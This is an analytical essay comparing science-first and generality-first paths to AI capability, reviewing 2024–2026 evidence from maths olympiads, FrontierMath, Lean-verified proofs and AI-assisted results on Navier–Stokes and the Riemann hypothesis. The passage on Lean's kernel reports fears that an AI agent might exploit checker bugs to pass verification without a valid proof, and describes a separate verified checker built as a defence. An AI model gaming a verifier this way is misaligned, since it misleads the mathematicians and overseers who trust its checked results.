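# Will AI automate research before it reaches general competence? What the 2024 to 2026 capability record shows

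## The two orderings and what each predicts

Research automation means AI carrying research from the choice of a question to a checked result without human direction. General competence means being able to do most cognitive tasks that people do, including unfamiliar and everyday ones, at about the level of a capable adult. Forecasters disagree about which will come first. On the *science-first path*, AI automates most research before it can do most other human work. On the *generality-first path*, AI can do most human work before it automates most research, or at the same time.

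Both definitions are based on what AI systems can do, whether or not employers use them for it. Both also set the threshold at "most" rather than "all", which matters because AI could take over most of research early and then need years for the last few tasks.

The order affects how much warning people get. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, expects AI to automate ordinary jobs first, so the public would live through several waves of automation before science speeds up. If AI automates research first, science may speed up without those earlier waves.

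### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of writing on transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term as AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that lacks many human skills could still meet that definition.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA), meaning one AI system, or a collection of them, that can do all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky thought that something narrower than artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be enough to make this century the most important in history, but he left open whether automated research or general competence would come first. In one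 scenario, developers train separate systems to write papers, design manufacturing processes, judge originality and manage other systems, which would fit the science-first path. In another, closer to the generality-first path, AI first gains generic human abilities, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming, and then studies science as a person would.

Later forecasts tend to start with the automation of AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), states the idea bluntly: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, follows a similar sequence. Kokotajlo told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the companies' actual plan is "to automate the AI research first so they can go faster".

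The AI Futures Project's later forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), sets out the milestones in order. First, an Automated Coder replaces the whole coding staff of an AI project. Then a Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researcher at setting directions and choosing experiments. A system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks comes only later. The forecasters call their translation from AI research ability to general ability "very rough", so the model is weakest where the two orderings diverge.

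Epoch AI stated the opposing view most clearly. It summed up the science-first position as "first automate science, then automate everything else" and predicted the reverse order, arguing that most research jobs need far more than abstract reasoning.

"General competence" is a safer term here than AGI, because AGI is used for both endpoints. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster, discusses in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Aschenbrenner applies it to systems that can do AI research on a computer, even if they cannot yet walk around an office.

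### Three claims about research

"AI will automate research" can mean that AI will automate AI research, the sciences whose results are easy to check automatically, or science as a whole. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so.

Unlike most research, nearly all AI research happens on computers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines what would follow if AI systems did all of it, and points out that better training methods and network designs need no new factories. But AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and Aschenbrenner regards that as the most important bottleneck. A new training method that works in a small test may still need a very expensive run to confirm it.

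Results are easier to check in some sciences than in others. A mathematician can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer will verify every step. A computer scientist can time a new algorithm against the old one. Success in these fields may be weak evidence of success in others. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark allows that mathematics and computer science could be "oddly amenable to AI-driven invention" and might be exceptions.

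The claim that AI will automate science as a whole is much larger. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI compressing decades of scientific progress into years or months. But Epoch AI judged that only six of the fourteen tasks a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists need abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

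These labels are Epoch AI's own guesses, and they cover physical as well as cognitive work. Research automation as defined above rules out human direction but allows a technician to follow an AI system's instructions. That weakens the objection from laboratory work, but the AI system would still have to coordinate people and keep a long project on course.

A forecaster can take the science-first side on one of these claims and the generality-first side on another. In the AI Futures Project's sequence, AI research is automated well before AI reaches general ability, but biology or chemistry might well be automated after that point, so any claim about the order has to specify the field of research.

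### The stages of research

Suppose a team suspects that a chatbot follows instructions less well when the instructions are in the middle of a long document. The team has to decide that this is worth a month's work (the question) and plan a comparison that could tell a real effect from chance (the design). It then writes the code, runs the chatbot and collects the answers (the execution), and turns those answers into a finding (the analysis). Next, it has to decide whether the finding will stand or whether some quirk of the chosen documents explains it (the judgement of sufficiency). The write-up should begin only after that decision.

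Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, is skill at choosing questions and experiments and at knowing when the evidence is enough. It matters most in open-ended research, where there is no fixed score to improve and the researcher must decide what evidence would settle the question.

Some stages of research are harder to automate than others. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) identifies four sources of difficulty: the inputs a task needs, the amount of computation, the complexity of the equipment, and how subjective the goal is. Choosing a research question is hard to automate because the inputs include colleagues' opinions, news articles and funding announcements. Recording from a living brain is hard because of the equipment. Choosing between two scientific models can depend on personal preference, which is difficult to specify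 as an objective for a computer. At the time of the paper's survey, most automation was confined to tasks with clearly specified objectives.

AI researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* said they could form hypotheses quickly but spent most of their time on implementation, and that both were crucial. They expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging. If they were right, AI could remove most of the hours from a research job and still leave a person making every important decision. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument in economic terms, that once 70% of something is automated, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck.

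So evidence about one stage of research is not evidence about every stage. A system that runs experiments well may be poor at choosing them, and a fluent paper can report a worthless study. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks. It rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. The list is useful mainly for showing which parts of the job a rising test score does not measure.

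Clark makes a coarser distinction, between AI engineering and AI research. He thinks AI can already automate vast parts of the engineering, perhaps all of it, but is unsure how much of the research it can do. He still sees a 60% or greater chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028, largely because he believes the field advances more through engineering than through radical ideas.

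### How AI systems learn and how researchers test them

A language model is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections, that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program or searching for a file, receives the result, and chooses the next action, repeating this until the task is done or the budget runs out.

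The harness is the software around a model, which supplies tools and memory and may allow repeated attempts. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together. Clark reports a large rise in scores on MLE-Bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions, between October 2024 and February 2026. The leading entries at the two dates used different models and different harnesses, so the models can't be credited with the whole improvement.

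A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check quickly and reliably. Such tasks matter because of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Karnofsky illustrates it with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing itself, starting with random moves. Each time one side wins, training adjusts the network slightly so that it associates the positions in that game more strongly with a win for that side. After a very large number of games, the network can predict from a position which side is likely to win.

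Developers can train a language model in a similar way on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This requires a way to check the answer, but no explanation of how to solve the problem. No such program exists for marking the choice of a research question. Human experts or other AI models can judge it, but experts are slow and AI judges make mistakes. Skill at verifiable tasks should therefore come early whichever ordering is correct.

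Researchers usually measure that skill with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Two common problems with benchmarks are saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. The practical maximum may be below 100%. For example, Clark notes that about 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known collection of images, are wrong or ambiguous. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in the training data, so a high score may reflect memory. One defence is to keep the material secret. Epoch AI, for instance, has a benchmark of puzzles from a game that it does not name (*9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, 2026).

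### What each path predicts

A capability profile is a system's strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task at a given time. The two orderings predict different profiles for the period just before AI automates most research.

| Kind of task | Science-first path | Generality-first path |
|---|---|---|
| Research work that a program can check | Strong early | Strong early |
| Choosing questions and judging evidence | Expert level while much ordinary work is still out of reach | Expert level only once most ordinary work is within reach |
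| Everyday computer work and paid jobs | A wide gap remains as research nears automation | Human level first, or at the same time as research |
| Unfamiliar puzzles with unstated rules | Can remain weak | Capable-adult level before most research is automated, or together with it |

The top row is the same for both orderings, and it includes much of the most striking news about AI. A new proof or a faster algorithm shows that AI can do more than before, but not which ordering is right, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers would produce such results under either one. A coding assistant that speeds up human researchers doesn't show which is right either, since both orderings include a period in which people do research with better tools.

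Scores rising in many fields at once also don't show which ordering is right. Epoch AI finds that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even between fields that seem to have little in common. It suggests that companies may be working on each field separately, for example by buying training data for each, or that some underlying general ability may be growing. A general ability would make a long-lasting gap between research and ordinary work harder to explain, but two scores can rise together and still pass the human level years apart.

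The paths differ in the middle rows, where a lot depends on how far reinforcement learning carries over from tasks that a program can grade to other tasks. If practice on proofs and code also improves the choice of research questions but does little for office work, the science-first path becomes likely. If it improves everything, ordinary work should be automated at about the same time as research or sooner. If it improves very little beyond the checkable tasks, AI would excel at the checkable parts of both research and ordinary jobs and stall on the rest. An observer who looked only at research could easily mistake this last case for the science-first path. Epoch AI treats the extent of this carry-over as an open question.

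A company's training choices can also shift a model's capability profile. The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts a year or two in which publicly available models fall well short of their potential on work unrelated to AI research, because the best staff concentrate on abilities that help to build the next model. Such a lag is weak evidence of how hard the neglected work is, and it could close quickly once developers turned to that work. It would still count toward the science-first path if AI automated most research before the lag closed.

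The record of 2024 to 2026 contains ten kinds of evidence that bear on these predictions: exams, formally checked proofs, search programs that look for better algorithms, laboratory discoveries, timed software tasks, graded research papers, tests of research judgement, observation inside AI companies, puzzles with unstated rules, and everyday computer work. Each helps distinguish the two orderings only if they would lead to different results. A capable system would score well on an exam with known answers under either ordering, because someone else has already chosen the questions and knows that they can be answered. Giving the same system both an open-ended study and an unfamiliar office job could produce a result that we would expect under only one ordering.

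## Exams with known answers: olympiads and expert question sets

In each of the last three years, AI companies have tested their systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for pre-university students. Contestants work on six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and full marks require a complete proof, not just a correct final answer.

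The marking takes a lot of preparation. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who blogs as vEnhance, says the markers, called coordinators, first solve a problem themselves and then work out which approaches contestants might take. Because the problem already has a solution, they can write the marking scheme before they see any scripts.

### From a specialised prover to a general model

In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They earned 28 points, one short of the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, chair of that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

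People first had to translate each problem by hand into formal mathematical language, because the systems could not take the exam paper as input. AlphaProof then proposed candidate answers and searched for steps in Lean that would prove or disprove each one. Lean automatically determined whether an attempt had succeeded, as the rules of chess do for AlphaZero. Training on each verified proof made AlphaProof's language model better at harder problems.

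This kind of training needs far more formal problems than people have written. Google DeepMind therefore trained another model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into formal statements, and AlphaProof practised on these for weeks. During the contest, it kept training on variations of the contest problems that it generated itself, until it found a full solution. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds once it had the formal version, but some other solutions took up to three days. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

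A year later, Google DeepMind used a version of its general language model that wrote proofs in prose instead of a formal language. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it worked from the official problems and finished within the contestants' time limit. It solved five problems for 35 points, enough for gold. About 11% of the human contestants won gold that year, according to The Express Tribune.

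The model still had help aimed at this kind of exam. In Deep Think mode, Gemini explores several approaches at once and combines them before answering. Google DeepMind also trained this version further with reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on how to approach the IMO. The commentary *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* makes the fair point that human contestants specialise far more than this.

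OpenAI announced the same score for its own experimental language model. Three former IMO medallists marked its proofs (Trends MENA, 2025).

Sources disagree about how official these results were. Luong and Lockhart describe Google DeepMind's result as officially graded and certified. A grader at the contest, writing in *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual coordinators is different from going through channels that all the officials endorse. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's score but said, in remarks quoted by The Sizzle, that the IMO could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or whether people had been involved. The proofs are public and there is little doubt that they are correct, but there is only the companies' word for how the models produced them.

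Even taken at face value, the 2025 gold medals were weaker evidence of progress than they seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, on which the hardest problems score 50. The models solved the five problems rated 25 or lower and failed the one rated 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, so the 2025 results could not show whether general models had caught up with it.

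The easiest problem exposed a weakness in both companies' models. It concerned covering a triangle of points with straight lines, and a person can solve it by noticing that one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The models used paragraphs of algebra instead. Epoch AI suspects that they lack the spatial intuition that makes this step obvious to people.

The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI. Each model had a single submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. Released models did much worse. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly held contests so that they can't have seen the answers, recorded scores below 40% on the same exam. Even those scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because MathArena had each model write 32 solutions and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament.

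This reliability is relevant to how far reinforcement learning can extend beyond tasks that a program can grade. No program can reliably check a proof in prose, although mathematicians largely agree on what makes one valid. A model that dependably writes valid proofs in prose has learned a standard that nobody has fully expressed in code. This is modest evidence that training can extend to the less checkable parts of research, and it would be stronger if Google DeepMind had explained how it graded prose proofs during training.

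### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (whose app is called RedNote in English), said their models had scored 42 out of 42 at the maths Olympiad. Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of three in its family, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

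Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit their solutions within a time limit, and sent them to the IMO's organisers for grading. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that the rules banned hints, edits and human selection among several solutions. Neither company published enough detail for outsiders to compare how much computing power they used or how many attempts they made.

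The organisers have confirmed less in public than they did in 2025. The closing notice, the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 Concludes in Shanghai* (2026), gives no AI scores. The claim that the organisers marked the two perfect papers therefore comes from the companies and press reports that repeat it.

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, ran his own test, giving the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math. He reported 42 points for each. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers, but some news coverage treated the scores as equal to the two Chinese results.

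Such scores can vary a lot between tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a perfect score in Das's test but got 35 points in a separate run by the coding-tool company Cline. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* also reports 42 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the cheapest strong performer. It scored 30 points for about twelve cents, which would just have cleared the gold threshold of 29. The median human contestant scored 16.

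The scores of 28, 35 and 42 points are hard to compare. The exam's content varies so much from year to year that the 2025 grader considered a precise comparison of models across years essentially impossible. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, warned in 2025 against simple comparisons even within one year when the companies choose their own testing methods. Still, the change is large, because a model available through ordinary paid access in 2026 reached a score that had required a specialised system and days of computing in 2024.

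### Research-level questions with a single answer

FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder than the IMO. It has 50 problems by professional mathematicians, and some can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A model can write and run Python code before submitting a final answer in a specified format. It doesn't need to supply a proof, so a model that finds the right answer by experiment and guesswork gets full credit.

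The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports the launch score and the GPT-6 Astra results, and says that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

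Between the last two scores, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to the June changelog entry in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Faults in an exam can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. In January, Epoch AI had to re-grade the models' answers to one problem because a fault in the grading program had affected earlier scores, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

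A rough calculation limits how much the repairs could matter. Epoch AI scored models on 48 of the original problems because it had published the other two as samples. If all 19 of the problems it later changed or removed were among those 48, and the old grading rejected every correct answer to them, only 29 fair problems would remain. GPT-5.4 Pro's score, based on 18 correct answers, would then be about 62% instead of 38%, and the launch score would rise from 5% to about 8%. On these extreme assumptions, the repairs would explain a good part of the final jump but very little of the rise since July 2025.

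A separate worry is that OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 scored Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If that access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the problems that Epoch AI held back. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the held-back problems, although the difference was not statistically significant. Astra's score of 97.6% allows about one mistake, so it must have solved nearly all the problems that OpenAI had not seen.

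Scores in programming contests have risen similarly. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), judges run each submitted program on hidden test cases. OpenAI said its models solved all twelve problems at the 2025 World Finals, and Google DeepMind said Gemini solved ten. The best human team solved eleven.

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 expert-written questions across many subjects, each with a short or multiple-choice answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the exam among tests of web search, so a score now partly measures skill at finding information. The card also includes the blocklist of pages that the model may not open.

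### How far exam success carries into research

Most of these exams have answers that a program can check, so rapid progress on them fits both the science-first and the generality-first path. Exams also spare contestants the decision that researchers face when they are stuck, which is whether to keep going, change the question or give up. An IMO contestant knows that each problem has a solution and that a well-prepared teenager could find it in an afternoon.

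The objection that exam problems are too short is weaker than it used to be. The IMO allows 90 minutes per problem on average, but Tier 4 problems can take an expert weeks. Both kinds of problem are guaranteed to have an answer, and scores are much lower on problems without that guarantee. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems, and the model resolved only 3%. They chose those problems partly for their difficulty and required proofs in Lean, so the lack of a guaranteed answer can't explain the whole gap.

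Exams do show a little about whether a model can tell when an argument is not good enough, which is one part of research judgement. An OpenAI researcher claimed that the company's 2025 model recognised that it had not solved the sixth IMO problem. Epoch AI found this plausible, because language models are decent judges of contest proofs. But mathematics has an established standard of proof, while researchers in an experimental science often have to argue about what the standard should be.

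Someone who gives these results more weight could reply that the type of system at the top has changed. In 2024 the best olympiad performer was a system that could only prove theorems. Harmonic's specialised prover solved the same five problems as the general models in 2025, and Axiom Math's matched them in Das's test a year later. But specialised provers no longer lead, and customers can also use general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to draft contracts.

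This reply weakens the case for one version of the science-first path, in which separate narrow systems each take over a piece of research, as in one of Karnofsky's scenarios. If the same model leads in mathematics, programming and expert questions, its skill is broad, at least within reasoning. But each of these exams gives the model a complete written question with a definite answer, and few office jobs consist of such questions.

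## Open mathematical problems and machine-checked proofs

During 2026, AI systems also resolved open problems, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Unlike exam questions, these problems were not guaranteed to have an answer. In November, a mathematician working with an AI model announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Several of the most important results came with a version in Lean, so a computer could check them long before anyone had read them in full.

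### From Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a large collection of unsolved problems, some famous and some that few people had tried. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published a study in which AI systems solved nine of them, including two that had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The systems combined language models with Lean, which verified the proofs. Although Erdős posed the problems, the solutions are autonomous discoveries, meaning new results for which an AI system chose the approach, did the work and checked it.

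Nine successes are hard to interpret without a count of failures. Adamczewski and Bloom's test provides one for a different system, GPT-6 Astra, which resolved two of 68 problems within a fixed budget.

The next result was on a much larger scale and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. A question about these equations is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation. The problem is to determine whether an idealised three-dimensional fluid that cannot be compressed, and that starts out moving smoothly, will stay smooth forever or whether its speed can rise to infinity within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean that the equations no longer fully described the flow.

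On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents ran simultaneously for about 88 hours, equivalent to one agent running for about a century, using an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, and a Lean check gave other mathematicians confidence in the result. It isn't clear how much of the approach came from OpenAI's mathematicians, so this is a less certain case of autonomous discovery than the Erdős problems.

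In OpenAI's proof, the fluid starts at rest and an outside force pushes it. The official problem allows such a force, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, but the proof leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without one. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. Three days later, the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

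### The dispute over credit

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published AI-assisted results on closely related problems. They proved blowups for three other systems of fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Stan points out that they released Lean files that anyone could check, while OpenAI had only described its proof on a press call.

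Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on this work. He and Alpöge had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the company might in principle have had access to them. OpenAI denied drawing on the work. It said that its researchers and agents "did not see any of their work through any means" before the public release, and that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex could have affected the model, even as training data. Hindustan Times reports that the second claim comes from an internal investigation, so outsiders must rely on the company's account.

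The dispute matters because the result shows more about AI if the agents found the approach themselves, which is the part of the work that mathematicians value most. If they began with somebody else's idea, they still carried out a very long and difficult plan, which is impressive but closer to execution than to research judgement. A Lean check covers only the finished proof, so it can't establish where the approach came from.

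Lean has also become a way to establish who proved a theorem first. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes researchers using Lean as a time-stamp, which lets them claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it.

### What a Lean check guarantees

In Lean, a large outer program translates what the author wrote, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks each step in that language. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without understanding its business.

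The kernel confirms that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but it cannot confirm that the statement means what the author thinks. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Under Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean using its "natural numbers", which include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean would still accept it as well-formed.

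People would notice that mistake quickly, since nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is more dangerous, because the proof checker would accept a proof of the easy version.

An expert can usually check whether a formal statement matches the original theorem by reading it, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom Math recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of its formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard's post suggests that the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them. He had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most irregular groups.

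Buzzard also recommends asking whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly the intended statement, and whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean itself. Even the first question can be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* adds that a proof should use only Lean's standard axioms. Otherwise an author could add the difficult part as an assumption.

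Possible faults in Lean became more worrying in 2026. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people discovered a burst of them in Lean's kernel and similar programs. Some users feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a valid proof. Breitner had seen no agent do so without being told to, but he still built a separate checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it will never accept a false theorem.

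A correct Lean proof can also come with an unreliable paper. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not correspond to the argument in its written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, no machine has checked the proof in the paper.

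### The October releases

In September, OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training, but the company did not name them. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. News reports gave different totals, partly because they counted different things.

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that one family can contain a main result along with its consequences or alternative proofs. The number of solved problems is therefore well below 722. An independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release put the number of solved open questions in the "hundreds" but did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times'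 *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

If each family corresponds to one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. This is only a rough guide to its ability, because OpenAI published just the results it judged significant and a family may not correspond to exactly one problem. The figure also can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's two out of 68, because the models and problems were different.

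Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to OpenAI's account in Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. People posed the questions, but on this account they did little or nothing to choose the approach. Some of the best-known results did not follow the standard procedure. One was a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, a weaker result related to the Riemann hypothesis, and a person edited that paper to make it easier to read.

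The amount of checking varied a lot. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains the model's claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that has been open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result. By 12 November, a sign error had led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code.

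The advisory panel had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power, and not to use breakthroughs as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power, statistics on attempted problems and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It did not publish the prompts or name the model, so its account of how much the system did alone is hard to test.

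On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results on well-known problems. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI's proof is meant to cover any number of dimensions. Another result was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. OpenAI released the model's output for both so that experts could start to examine it.

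OpenAI withheld the third. It said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. This is related to another Millennium Prize Problem, which also asks about a property called the mass gap. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof and, according to Hindustan Times, wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Caution about an unchecked proof is reasonable, but OpenAI announced a major result before other mathematicians could examine it, so for now the claim adds little to the evidence.

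### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger but appear at irregular intervals. A known formula estimates how many primes are below any given number. The hypothesis implies that the true count stays about as close to this estimate as possible.

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. These numbers have two parts and can be drawn as points on a plane. The claim is that every point where the function equals zero has a first part of exactly one-half, apart from certain well-understood exceptions. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

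On 20 November, Alpöge released a Lean proof of about 17 million lines, which he made with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose the problem himself, and says in a note published with the proof that he had been preparing for it since his student days.

Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the approach. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on a function that vanishes several times at the same point. Mathematicians detect this by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says that he found a simplified setting where combining two ideas could get around this difficulty, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding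 situation for the real problem.

Claude then proposed much of the technical argument. Alpöge expects one of its suggestions to astonish other mathematicians. It uses theta lifts, a technique for carrying highly symmetric functions from one setting to another, and each lift imitates one extra order of vanishing. To handle a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved.

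This was a collaboration, not an autonomous discovery, but it is some of the best evidence so far that an AI system can make a bold choice of method, which is part of research judgement. The evidence rests on an account by Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Claude compiled its timeline. The account came out in the week Anthropic went public, though Alpöge rejects the cynical explanation of that timing. Readers can rely on the Lean proof for the theorem instead of trusting him, but the proof doesn't show how he and Claude divided the work.

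Alpöge also credits OpenAI's published results with giving him ideas, so the proof drew on a rival company's AI-generated mathematics as well as on human work. In one of those results, he recognised a version of Stepanov's argument without the repeated vanishing.

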